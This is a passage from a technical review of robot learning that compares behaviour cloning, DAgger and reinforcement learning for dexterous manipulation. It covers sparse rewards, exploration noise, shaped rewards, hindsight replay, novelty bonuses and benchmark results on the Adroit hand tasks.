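For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each of the demonstrator's commands before the robot executes it, but record the command without the noise. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the next recorded commands show how the demonstrator brings it back. Rajeswaran and colleagues added noise to their hand demonstrations for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing noisy recordings with ordinary ones, because noisy recordings alone contain too little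 of the normal path. With this mixture, the error in operation grows at most in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

Storing the clean commands is important because cloning the noisy ones was catastrophic in tests on the running robot. Cloning clean commands recorded under fairly strong noise worked as well as methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator. The demonstrators in these tests were trained networks, which respond to a disturbance at once. Human operators are slower, and Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks.

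### Asking the demonstrator for help

Instead of guessing where the clone will go wrong, one can let it go wrong and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a clone on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the clone control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of those states with the action they would take.
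4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, so that a poor clone does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

The error rate ε now refers to states that the learned policy itself visits, and Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uHε. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can repair any mistake in three steps, u is 3 and the bound in the earlier example falls from 2.5 to 3 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.15. If the ball has rolled off the table and the demonstrator cannot retrieve it, u may be as large as H, which would return the bound to 2.5.

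After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. Mario learned to free himself from obstacles and covered about 3,000 units of stages about 4,200 units long. Such gains are not guaranteed in general. Foster and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, consulting the demonstrator cannot improve on their guarantee for cloning when the policy uses the same network at every step. But that guarantee assumes the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image and probably could not represent a human player's steering, which may be why DAgger helped so much.

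Labelling is hard work for people. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues note in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) that a person who labels actions without controlling the vehicle does not feel their effect, and so reacts late and overcorrects. People also spend much of their effort labelling states that a competent driver would never enter. HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" variant, lets the person watch, take over when necessary and hand back control, and it adds only the person's driving to the training data.

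The method of Spencer and colleagues also learns from the moments when the person does not intervene. It assumes that the robot's behaviour was good enough whenever the person let it continue, and that something was wrong just before the person stepped in. With a few hundred samples of human control, about a minute of driving, it learned to avoid collisions. The person's decisions to intervene or not provide feedback that ordinary cloning lacks, but this feedback measures the supervisor's satisfaction, so training aims only for behaviour that the supervisor would not interrupt.

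### Why drift is not exploration

The demonstrators in the earlier example grip a box from the top or the side and never push it, although pushing always works. A clone might close its fingers too early, knock the box and slide it onto the marked spot. It has then found the best strategy by accident, but it gets no feedback on where the box ended up, so it is no more likely to push the box next time.

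DAgger would make the push less likely. The demonstrator would label the state just before the collision with the correct way to finish a top grip, and retraining would remove the error that led to the push. Training with the method of Spencer and colleagues might keep the push if the supervisor let it happen, but it would not make the robot look for such alternatives.

Exploration also involves choosing where to go, whereas drift depends on the clone's prediction errors and the physics of the task. Foster and colleagues give an example in which one state that the demonstrator never enters would reveal which of two policies the demonstrator is following. A learner that deliberately goes there finds the right policy within a few episodes. DAgger does not seek out that state, and in the worst case it does no better than the limit for learning from recordings alone.

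All the bounds in this section concern how far a clone falls short of its demonstrator, which is a separate problem from its inability to exceed the demonstrator. The box demonstrators succeed 51 per cent of the time. If compounding error reduces their clone to 40 per cent, better recordings, chunks or DAgger can recover the lost 11 points. None of these methods rewards pushing, which would bring the other 49 points. As the clone gets closer to its demonstrators, the total-variation ceiling on how often it can succeed in ways they never showed also falls.

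## How a sparse reward turns missing behaviour into missing feedback

RL can reinforce the push that the box demonstrators never used, but only after the robot has pushed the box at least once. Similarly, with a sparse reward, RL can't reinforce completing the task until an attempt succeeds. Before then, every failure gets the same reward, so the learning algorithm can't use the reward to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

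### Waiting for the first success

If each episode succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average, and the probability that N episodes contain no success is (1 − p)ᴺ. In manipulation, p can be very small because several stages all have to go right. Suppose a task has five stages and the robot completes each one it reaches with probability 0.3. Then

p = 0.3⁵ = 0.00243

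and the first success takes about 412 episodes on average. There is still a 37 per cent chance that 412 episodes contain no success, and a robot needs 1,232 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. At a minute per episode, that is more than 20 hours of failure.

One weak stage can make the wait for a reward impractically long. If the robot passes each of the first four stages with probability 0.3 and the fifth with probability 0.001, it waits over 120,000 episodes on average. If the policy never takes an action that the fifth stage requires, the robot never receives the reward.

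The later stages also get the least practice. In the five-stage example, about 8 episodes in 1,000 reach the last stage. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in a real task, where a two-armed robot packs a phone into a box in four stages over about 700 control steps. The cloned VLA completed the first stage in all 20 trials but reached the last one, closing the lid, in seven.

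### When every attempt fails

The basic policy gradient weights each episode by its return. If every episode in a batch returns zero, the gradient is zero and the network does not change. When each episode succeeds with probability p = 0.00243, this happens in 86 per cent of batches of 64 episodes.

Penalising failure does not help a policy that always fails. If every failed episode returns −1 instead of 0, the terms in the policy gradient are no longer zero, but they still average out to zero in expectation, because raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the others. An update from a finite batch therefore pushes the network in a random direction. Many algorithms subtract the average return first, which makes every term zero again.

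Some popular methods for training VLAs compare attempts within a group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the robot makes G attempts from the same starting scene, and the algorithm scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. With one success among eight attempts, the success scores +7/8 and each failure −1/8. If all eight fail, all the scores are zero. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, give the average number of attempts needed for one group with mixed results:

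G / (1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ)

For G = 8, this is about 14 attempts when p = 0.1 and 415 when p = 0.00243. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model agents, which also often get a reward only for the final outcome.

Methods that learn a value function, or *critic*, have the same problem. If every stored step has zero reward, a critic that outputs zero for every state and action satisfies the Bellman equation on all of those steps. This critic rates all actions equally, so it can't show the policy how to improve. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) uses a reward of −1 for every step before success, with γ = 0.98. If the robot never succeeds, a critic that outputs −50 everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation, and it also rates all actions equally.

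A real critic's value estimates are never perfectly flat, and their accidental slopes can mislead the policy. *Actor-Critic for Continuous Action Chunks* (2025) reports severely biased value estimates for unseen states in sparse-reward tasks. Successful demonstrations in the training data give the critic some rewards to learn from, but mainly for states and actions near the demonstrated path. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman et al., 2026) notes that a weak starting policy collects mostly failures and that training often makes it collapse.

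A robot that regularly earns rewards can still lack feedback about one action. Suppose a policy cloned from the box demonstrators gives the push a probability of 0.0001 instead of zero. The policy gradient for the push is then 0.0001 × (1 − 0.51), or about 0.00005, compared with 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.51) = 0.009 for the side grip. The push is the much better action, but RL initially raises the side grip's score about 180 times faster.

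### Why added noise seldom finds a new strategy

The simplest way to make a robot try something else is to add random noise to its commands, but noise drawn independently at each step largely cancels out. If each command specifies a small movement of the hand and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, 50 steps of noise displace the hand by about 7 millimetres (√50), whereas the same 1-millimetre error repeated 50 times would displace it by 50 millimetres. If the commands are target positions, the errors do not accumulate, and the hand trembles around its planned path.

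Joints also have to move together. If a new grasp requires each of 20 joints to move in the correct one of two directions, independent noise gets all the directions right about once in a million tries. Khandate, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Exploration for Reinforcement Learning of Dexterous Manipulation*, write the condition for turning an object held between the fingertips as

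J · Δq = G · Δp

Δq is the change in the joint angles and Δp is the change in the object's position and orientation. The matrix J converts joint movement into movement of the fingertips at the points of contact, and G converts object movement into movement of the same points on the object's surface. The two sides must match for every finger holding the object. A random Δq almost always violates this, so a finger slips or loses contact.

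Khandate and colleagues point out that a single random action can easily make the robot drop the object, and that the robot cannot then recover. If noise has a 2 per cent chance of causing a drop at each step, the robot still holds the object after 100 steps in only 13 per cent of episodes. Before contact the difficulty is different, because small changes to a reach that misses the object all leave the object where it was.

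Adding noise to a policy's actions mostly produces clumsy versions of the strategy it already uses. If pushing the box requires the hand to be 5 centimetres lower than in a top grip, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the hand is low enough about once in 3.5 million draws. Larger noise would reach that height more often but would ruin the rest of the movement. Yang and colleagues varied the noise in RL training of a VLA and found that low noise produced too little exploration, while high noise destabilised training.

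### Noise that persists

Noise can instead stay the same, or nearly the same, for several steps, so that the hand moves steadily in an unusual direction. Zhou and colleagues tested this on flow-based VLAs that predict chunks of target positions. They either drew new noise for each action in the chunk or shared one draw across the whole chunk, with the same standard deviation for each action. After 50 updates, success from random starting states had changed as follows:

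| Simulated task | Before RL | Independent noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a bottle | 71% | 74% | 92% |
| Click a bell | 73% | 86% | 94% |

Part of this advantage may be specific to the training method, because the robot practised inside a learned video model that predicts what the cameras would show, and jerky movements make those predictions less accurate.

Yang and colleagues let the noise change gradually:

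εₜ₊₁ = ρ · εₜ + √(1 − ρ²) · ζₜ

where ζ is fresh noise and a ρ close to 1 makes the noise change slowly. They also set separate noise levels for position, rotation and gripper. On long simulated tasks, their policy reached 90 per cent success in about 40 training steps, compared with 80 for ordinary Gaussian noise, but the final success rates were similar. On a real arm learning to pick up a banana, success after an hour was 21 out of 25 with structured noise and 14 out of 25 without. Both policies started at zero, and people occasionally intervened during training, so the robots did not necessarily find their first successes alone.

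A policy can also explore by choosing whole chunks of actions. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, trained a flow model on recorded behaviour, sampled several five-step chunks from it and executed the one with the highest estimated value. Early in training, the arm paused less and covered more space than when it chose single actions in the same way. On simulated tasks with four cubes, the final success rate was 73 per cent with chunks and 12 per cent without. Chunks also speed up value learning, so better exploration explains only part of the difference.

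Persistence alone was not enough. When Li and colleagues added action chunks to a standard RL method with Gaussian actions and no constraint to stay near the recorded behaviour, success on three-cube tasks fell from 41 to 11 per cent. The useful coherence came from the data, so exploration that uses chunks and stays near the data favours sequences that resemble recorded ones and would hardly ever produce the missing push.

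Longer chunks also enlarge the search space. A ten-step chunk for a hand with 24 joints contains 240 numbers. In the tests by Li and colleagues, performance improved as chunks grew to 10 steps, but at 50 steps the robot never succeeded. Near contact, even short chunks may be too long. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learns how long its chunks should be. The robot used long chunks to carry cubes through the air and chunks of one or two steps to grasp and place them. *SEAR* (2026) combines the benefits of long and short chunks by training with long chunks and replanning more often during execution.

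### The combination lock

Theorists study hard exploration with a model that resembles a combination lock. The lock has ten positions and four buttons. At each position, one button advances the lock and the other three send it back to the start. The only reward comes when the lock opens. A robot that presses buttons at random gets the sequence right once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or about once in a million.

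A cloned policy that presses the correct button with probability 0.9 at every position opens the lock in 35 per cent of attempts, which gives RL plenty of successes to learn from. If the demonstrations leave that probability at 0.001 for just one position, the policy needs about 2,600 attempts on average to succeed once.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a stronger result for a similar chain of states with four actions in each. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the size of the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for a long chain of about H states. For H = 1,000, that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy is far from optimal. Even averaging over every possible episode, which would remove sampling error, would therefore give a gradient too small to use.

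Some methods can open the lock easily. A robot that can see which position it has reached and remembers which buttons have failed there needs at most 31 attempts, because it can press at most three wrong buttons at each of the ten positions before it succeeds. Agarwal and colleagues note that exploration algorithms for small, finite problems solve such chains efficiently. But a robot hand has no numbered positions and almost never returns to exactly the same state.

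### Changing where practice begins

The lock also becomes easier if practice can begin at any position. When an episode starts at the last position, a random press opens the lock a quarter of the time. Once the robot has learned the last button, episodes that start one position earlier begin to succeed, and so on back to the first position.

Agarwal and colleagues make this precise for policies with a separate probability for every action in every state:

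J(best) − J(π) ≤ D · G / (1 − γ)

G is the improvement that the gradient predicts for the most promising change to the policy. D is the largest ratio, across all states, between the share of time the best policy spends in a state and the probability that a training episode starts there. If episodes start equally often at each of the ten lock positions, D is at most 10, so a small gradient means that the policy is nearly optimal. If they all start at the first position, D is infinite, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to optimal.

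*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) likewise relies on varied starting states, and shows why with a chain where the penalty per step is 1 at the left end, 2 in the middle and 0 at the right end. A policy that stays on the left can get stuck there because going slightly further right only increases its total penalty.

A simulator can easily start an episode halfway through a task. Nair and colleagues started some episodes from states in human demonstrations. Khandate and colleagues needed no demonstrations. Their program grew a tree of reachable grasps. It repeatedly chose a random target state, moved the nearest known grasp towards it while keeping at least three fingers on the object, and discarded grasps that could not be stable. RL episodes then started from states in the tree. The resulting policies could turn concave and elongated objects in mid-air, including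 on a real hand.

Success depends heavily on the choice of starting states. In the phone-packing task, Zhou and colleagues trained on four separate stages, starting from recorded states. The robot completed the whole task in 15 of 20 trials when they practised all the stages equally often, but in only four when they practised each stage as often as the policy naturally reached it. This practice took place in the learned video model. On a physical robot, someone would have had to arrange the phone, box and lid before each attempt.

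### Paying for partial progress

A shaped reward gives the robot feedback before its first full success. Zhou and colleagues compared a single reward for packing the phone with separate rewards for its four stages, starting every episode from the beginning. The stage rewards raised the share of attempt groups with mixed results from 51 to 94 per cent. But the later stages still got little practice, and the robot completed the task in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 10 under the single reward, a difference that could easily be chance.

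Shaped rewards can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a robot gets 0.05 for every step in which its palm is near the ball and 1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode. Hovering near the ball for 100 steps earns 5, while finishing promptly earns little more than 1. *Actor-Critic for Continuous Action Chunks* attributes one training failure to a robot learning to exploit a badly specified auxiliary reward of this sort.

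Deng and colleagues avoid that problem by limiting the size of the extra reward. Their total reward is success + 0.2 · q, where q is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the movement, such as how gently the robot touches objects that are not part of the task. Every success therefore scores higher than every failure, but failures can still get different scores. On four simulated tasks, the method reached target success rates with up to 56 per cent fewer attempts. However, a hand that never moves would also get full marks for gentleness. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like ordinary GRPO, needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds.

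### Relabelling failures

*Hindsight experience replay* turns a failure into a success at a different task. The policy and the critic receive the goal as an additional input. If the robot was supposed to push a block to point A but pushed it to point B, the computer stores the episode twice, once as a failure with goal A and once as a success with goal B. This gives the critic rewards to learn from without anyone having to design a measure of progress, and what it learns about reaching B may help with A.

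The robot can only learn about results it has already produced. Nair and colleagues tested hindsight replay on three simulated tasks with random action noise. The robot learned to push a block and slide a puck, but never to lift a block to a target in the air. Random actions almost never grasped the block, so the relabelled goals were all on the table. If the robot never touches the block, the relabelled goal is the block's original position, and every action appears equally successful.

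"Hindsight Experience Replay" started half the episodes with the block already in the gripper, and lifting became the easiest of its three tasks. Nair and colleagues solved the lifting task without that help by adding 100 human demonstrations, which showed the robot how to grasp. Hindsight replay is also a less natural fit when success depends on how the robot handles an object, such as whether it damages it, and not just on where the object ends up.

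### Rewarding novelty

A *novelty bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A typical bonus is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits to the situation. It is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In the combination lock, such a bonus would reward the robot for each new position it reached, long before the lock opened.

Deciding what to count is the difficult part with a robot hand. If a program divides the range of each of 24 joints into ten intervals, there are 10²⁴ possible hand positions, and the robot can collect bonuses indefinitely by waving its fingers in the air. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) instead counts which finger has touched which region of the object's surface. It keeps separate counts for different object positions and goals, because a contact that is familiar in one situation may be needed in another. In a test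 where the robot had to push a box in one of two opposite directions, separate counts raised the success rate from 18 to 100 per cent.

Contact counts alone give no guidance until a finger touches something, so ContactExplorer adds a second bonus for moving fingers towards regions they have rarely touched. Both bonuses reward only improvements on the best score so far in the episode, so the robot cannot increase its reward by repeating the same contact.

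Liu and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated tasks for robot hands. The average success rate was 86 per cent with ContactExplorer, 58 per cent with the task reward alone, and between 54 and 56 per cent with three earlier novelty bonuses, so the earlier bonuses did not help on average. One rewarded unfamiliar distances between hand and object, which a robot can vary without touching anything. Another relied on contact forces, which change too abruptly to predict well.

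The largest difference was in retrieving an object from a walled space, where ContactExplorer succeeded 88 per cent of the time and every other method scored zero. Removing either of its two bonuses lowered the rate to 36 per cent. Starting the hand close to the object, with no novelty bonus, gave 33 per cent.

This exploration ran in 2,048 parallel simulated environments, and the program always had access to the object's exact position. The researchers then cloned a policy from 1,000 successful simulated episodes and ran it on a real robot hand that had to pull an object out of a packed row. The policy exposed the object in 23 of 30 trials and moved it to the goal in 10, compared with 11 and 1 for a policy trained without the bonuses. The method is less suitable for tasks that repeat the same contacts in the same situation, because the bonus for those contacts fades while the robot still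 needs to make them.

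## What dexterous-hand benchmarks show

Robot hands are a hard test for both behaviour cloning and RL. In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared cloning, RL and a combination of the two on four simulated hand tasks. Other researchers have since tried newer networks and larger datasets on the same tasks. Their results help distinguish failures caused by too little data from limits of imitation itself.

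### The four Adroit tasks

All four tasks use the simulated 24-joint Adroit hand, and relocation is the ball task.

| Task | What the hand has to do | What changes between episodes | Test for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Pick up a ball and carry it to a target | Positions of ball and target | Ball within a set distance of the target |
| Pen | Turn a pen in the fingers to match a target | Target orientation | Orientations match within a tolerance |
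| Door | Undo a latch and swing the door open | Position of the door | Door touches the stopper at the far end |
| Hammer | Pick up a hammer and drive in a nail | Position of the nail | Whole nail is inside the board |

In the pen task, the base of the hand stays still and the policy commands only the 24 joints. In the other tasks, the policy also moves the hand through space. In the door task, friction and a constant torque hold the latch shut, and the policy gets no explicit information about the latch. In the hammer task, friction lets the nail resist up to 15 newtons, so the hand has to hit it hard.

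Later papers set numeric thresholds for success. *Going with the Flow* (2026) counts the door as open once it turns more than 1.35 radians, or about 77 degrees. It counts the pen as aligned when a similarity score between the pen's orientation and the target exceeds 0.90. If that score is the cosine of the angle between them, the pen can be up to about 26 degrees off.

### What 25 demonstrations added to RL

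Rajeswaran and colleagues trained behaviour-cloned policies on 25 successful demonstrations of each task, and the policies usually failed. In the hammer task, the policy could often pick up the hammer but rarely swung it close to the nail.

When the only reward was for success, RL without demonstrations learned nothing on the relocation, hammer and door tasks because the hand never succeeded by chance. It did learn the pen task, probably because the pen starts in the hand, so the hand doesn't have to reach for or grasp it. The RL algorithm was the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to control how much the action probabilities change.

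The researchers then started RL from the cloned policy and kept using the demonstrations during training, a method they call "demonstration augmented policy gradient" (DAPG). The table gives the hours of robot time each approach needed to reach a 90 per cent success rate.

| Task | RL alone, sparse reward | RL alone, shaped reward | DAPG, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | never | 98 | 5.77 |
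| Hammer | never | 50 | 6.1 |
| Door | never | 16.2 | 4.67 |
| Pen | 322 | 96 | 3.33 |

These hours count only simulated movement. Each round of training used 200 two-second episodes, so the 5.77 hours for relocation equal 52 rounds, or 10,400 episodes. DAPG was about 17 times faster than RL with a shaped reward on relocation, 8 times faster on the hammer, 3.5 times on the door and 29 times on the pen.

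A behaviour-cloned policy that usually fails can still be very useful to RL. If it succeeds in one episode in 100, a round of 200 episodes has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one success. That is enough for the policy gradient to start improving the policy, whereas a hand that begins with random movements may never succeed.

Demonstrations were not enough with every algorithm. Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested DDPGfD, which stores demonstrations alongside the robot's own experience and learns a critic from both. DAPG had learned all four tasks well before DDPGfD showed signs of progress.

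Demonstrations also helped when the researchers varied the object's size and mass during training. RL with a shaped reward could not learn to handle the whole range in the time it needed for a single object, but DAPG could with only the sparse reward.

### How DAPG leaves the demonstrations behind

After cloning, DAPG updates the policy along the sum of two gradients:

g = Σ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s) over the robot's own steps + Σ w ∇ log π(a|s) over the demonstrated steps

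The first sum is an ordinary policy gradient. The *advantage*, A(s, a), is the value of an action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state, so the update favours actions that turned out better than usual. The second sum is the cloning gradient multiplied by a weight w.

Keeping the cloning gradient during RL is useful because a task has several stages. At first the hand rarely grips the hammer well, so the recordings of the swing help little. Once RL has improved the grip, the hand reaches the states where those recordings apply. By then, a policy that used the demonstrations only at the start would have lost much of what they contained.

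The weight shrinks during training:

w = λ₀ · λ₁ᵏ · max A, with λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95

Here k is the number of updates so far and max A is the largest advantage among the robot's recent steps. Early on, the formula treats the demonstrated actions as at least as good as anything the policy does. The factor 0.95ᵏ halves about every 13.5 updates and had fallen to 0.07 by update 52, when relocation reached 90 per cent success.

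The box example shows why the imitation term's weight has to shrink. Suppose the policy gives the push a tiny probability instead of zero, and the imitation term keeps a constant weight of 0.1 relative to the reward term. Training settles where the two terms cancel, at 79.5 per cent pushes, 18 per cent top grips and 2.5 per cent side grips, and the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time. As the weight falls towards zero, the success rate can rise towards 100 per cent. With a constant weight above about 0.49, the imitation term would outweigh the advantage of pushing, and the probability of a push would fall towards zero.

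But shrinking the imitation weight w does not make the robot try anything new. DAPG also needs the clone to succeed occasionally, because w is proportional to the largest advantage. In a round with no successes, the imitation term would vanish along with the reward term if the value estimates were accurate.

Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran DAPG on a physical three-fingered hand. They recorded 20 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's fingers themselves. They describe these demonstrations as "slow and suboptimal", but using them still cut the time to learn to turn a valve from 7.4 hours to 3.0, and to flip a box from 4.1 hours to 1.5. Training continued until the policy succeeded in all ten test episodes, so imperfect demonstrations did not prevent reliable performance. The reward grew steadily as the valve or box approached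 its target angle, which made exploration much easier than in the simulated tests with a sparse reward.

### Clone scores on the D4RL datasets

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) turned the Adroit tasks into a benchmark for offline RL, which learns from fixed recordings without new attempts. It provides three datasets for each task. The "human" set contains the 25 demonstrations from 2017. The "expert" set comes from a policy fine-tuned with RL and contains a million steps for most tasks. The "cloned" set is half demonstrations and half attempts by a behaviour-cloned policy. According to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the clone made 2,500 attempts, and the demonstration half consists of repeated copies of the original recordings.

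The benchmark rescales each policy's average return:

score = 100 · (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Random joint commands score 0, and a clone fine-tuned with RL scores 100. Clones trained on each dataset scored as follows:

| Task | Human data | Cloned data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 34.4 | 56.9 | 85.1 |
| Hammer | 1.5 | 0.8 | 125.6 |
| Door | 0.5 | −0.1 | 34.9 |
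| Relocation | 0.0 | −0.1 | 101.3 |

These scores are returns, not success rates. In the hammer task, for instance, they ranged from about −250 to over 16,000, so they reflect more than whether the nail went in.

With 25 demonstrations, three of the four clones scored about as well as random commands. Adding thousands of attempts by a failing clone did not help them, since those attempts contained few successes to copy. With expert data, the same cloning method scored above 100 on two tasks. The cloning objective can therefore produce a policy that hammers nails if the data is good enough.

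There was roughly 100 times as much expert data as human data, and it came from a neural network instead of a person. Fu and colleagues point out that a clone's network may be unable to represent human behaviour. The scores do not show how much of the improvement came from more data and how much from a demonstrator that was easier to copy. The expert had also learned its skill through RL, so the clone was copying the results of earlier exploration.

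Cloning expert data did not always produce a good policy. On the door task, the cloned policy scored only 34.9, although the recordings contained enough information for a much higher score. Advantage-weighted regression, which resembles cloning but gives more weight to actions with higher estimated advantages, scored 102.9 on the same data.

Reward information helped much less with the human data. None of the offline RL methods scored above 10 on the hammer, door or relocation task. So few recordings provide little evidence for estimating the value of actions the demonstrator did not take, and offline RL cannot test those actions.

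The choice of dataset affects what later experiments can show. *OGPO* (2026), which uses RL to fine-tune generative clones, is tested on all four Adroit tasks but pretrains on the expert recordings, so its clones start with behaviour that RL has already improved. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses only 10 demonstrations for each of three tasks, which leaves much more for the robot to learn from its own attempts.

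### Failures that better cloning can cure

All 25 demonstrations of each Adroit task end in success. A policy that reproduced the demonstrated behaviour perfectly would also succeed nearly every time, provided its observations included everything the demonstrators responded to. A clone that fails most of its attempts is therefore well below the success rate that imitation allows. Its failures are more likely due to too little data, drift away from the demonstrated states or an unsuitable network than to a limit of imitation itself.

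Newer networks do much better with the same number of demonstrations. In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained a Behavior Transformer, which chooses among a few typical actions and adds a predicted adjustment, on 25 demonstrations per task. It succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the door, 65 on the pen, 23 on the hammer and 20 on relocation. A diffusion clone, trained without reward, opened the door more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the best-scoring version from each training run, which slightly inflates these figures.

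The choice of learning method can decide whether a robot hand succeeds at a task. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*, Arunachalam, Silwal and colleagues (2022) recorded 30 demonstrations of each of three tasks on a physical four-fingered Allegro hand. Behaviour-cloned neural networks failed in every trial. The researchers also tested a nearest-neighbour method, which reuses the actions recorded in the situations most similar to the current one. Given the positions of the fingertips and the object, it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials at flipping a block, 60 per cent at turning a knob and 100 per cent at rotating a cube by 90 degrees.

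Each task had only ten trials, but the difference is too large to be chance. The recordings contained enough information to do the tasks, and the neural networks failed to use it. Arunachalam and colleagues argue that the cloned policies failed because, with so few demonstrations, they drifted out of the states that the recordings covered. The nearest-neighbour method can always choose actions close to recorded ones.

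More demonstrations help too, but unevenly. Mosbach, Moraw and Behnke (2022), in *Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations*, collected 200 demonstrations for each of four new tasks with a simulated arm and hand. They compared clones with RL policies that practised in 16,384 parallel simulations. Each RL policy trained for 524 million steps, equivalent to about 200 days of continuous robot time. The success rates were:

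| Method | Open a drawer | Open a door | Pour from a cup | Lift an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 100% | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| RL alone, sparse reward | 100% | 0% | 48% | 14% |
| RL alone, shaped reward | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| DAPG, sparse reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the door task, the cloned policy almost always opened the door, although it was trained without a reward. RL with a sparse reward never learned to open it in half a billion steps of practice, because random hand movements do not turn the handle and then pull.

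Lifting was the hardest task to clone. The object always had the same shape, but it began in a random position and orientation, and operators often had to adjust their grip or try again. Such recordings are hard to imitate, and reliable cloning might need far more than 200 of them. With the same recordings and a sparse reward, DAPG never failed in the final tests. Its imitation weight started at 50 and fell by 1 per cent per round, reaching 1 after about 390 of the 1,000 rounds.

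### Repairing a clone with small corrections

If most of a clone's failures come from small errors, RL may not have to change the clone much. Yuan and colleagues freeze the clone and train a residual policy, using a reward that only signals success. They limit the corrections in two ways. The correction to each part of the action stays between −α and α, where α is usually close to the typical size of an action in the demonstrations. The robot also applies the correction only some of the time:

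action = a_base + a_residual with probability ε, otherwise a_base

The probability ε rises steadily from 0 to 1, over 100,000 steps in most of the hand tasks. The clone therefore chooses most actions on its own while the residual policy's corrections are still random, so the robot keeps receiving rewards as the residual policy learns.

This method raised success to nearly 100 per cent on every Adroit task, including the hammer and relocation tasks, where the Behavior Transformer had started at 23 and 20 per cent. Earlier residual methods without its limits performed poorly with the same cloned policies. Ankile and colleagues later used a residual policy on a physical robot.

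Updating the clone's own network was much less reliable. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which usually starts with random values and so changes the policy in arbitrary directions. In their cube-stacking example, the robot arm could still grasp a cube after 100 updates but no longer placed it accurately. After 200, it struggled to grasp the cube and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had little chance of relearning either skill.

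Long episodes make this worse. In a task where an arm had to turn a tap, none of the methods that updated the clone directly succeeded. When the frozen clone controlled the first 120 steps of each episode and RL trained only on the rest, the success rate rose to 100 per cent. The clone brought the arm close enough to the goal for RL to find the reward.

Another remedy, offline-to-online RL, is to train the critic on recordings before the robot practises. Researchers often test this on versions of the Adroit tasks with a binary success reward. Yuan and colleagues tested one such method, Cal-QL, with different datasets. It learned much faster when the recordings included attempts by a behaviour-cloned policy as well as the 25 demonstrations. The demonstrations contain only successes, so they give the critic no examples of actions that lead to failure. Cal-QL could still exceed 90 per cent success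 with demonstrations alone, but only with a small policy network and after much more practice.

Tests on a physical robot also suggest that RL can correct some large failures quickly. In *SmoothRL* (2026), a policy that had to cap a pen made nearly the same movement wherever the cap was, and succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Online RL raised this to 67 per cent in its initial phase, mainly by removing a systematic offset, and to 83 per cent after 250 episodes. In the same tests, success rose from 39 to 94 per cent at tossing and from 30 to 90 per cent at opening a box.

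These results show that RL is very good at making a cloned strategy reliable, but they are weaker evidence that it can find a new one. Yuan and colleagues assume that the cloned policy can make progress on the task and that small adjustments will correct its errors. A residual policy limited to small corrections could straighten a crooked grip on the box, but it could not turn a top grip into a push.

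### Strategies outside the demonstrations

Success rates on the Adroit tasks are weak evidence about the limits on how much new behaviour a policy can discover. The demonstrated strategies already work, so a policy can score 100 per cent without finding another. Checking whether RL has gone beyond its demonstrations requires looking at the policy's movements.

In Mosbach and colleagues' pouring task, the demonstrators picked up the cup and poured its contents into a bowl. RL without demonstrations instead learned to knock the cup over with the robot's palm so that it emptied into the bowl. DAPG stayed close to the demonstrated movement, although it had the same freedom to practise. The demonstrations led the robot quickly to a reliable solution and made it less likely to find others. Here that was an advantage, because knocking the cup over is an undesirable way to pour. If the demonstrated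 method had been the worse one, the same effect would have kept the robot from improving.

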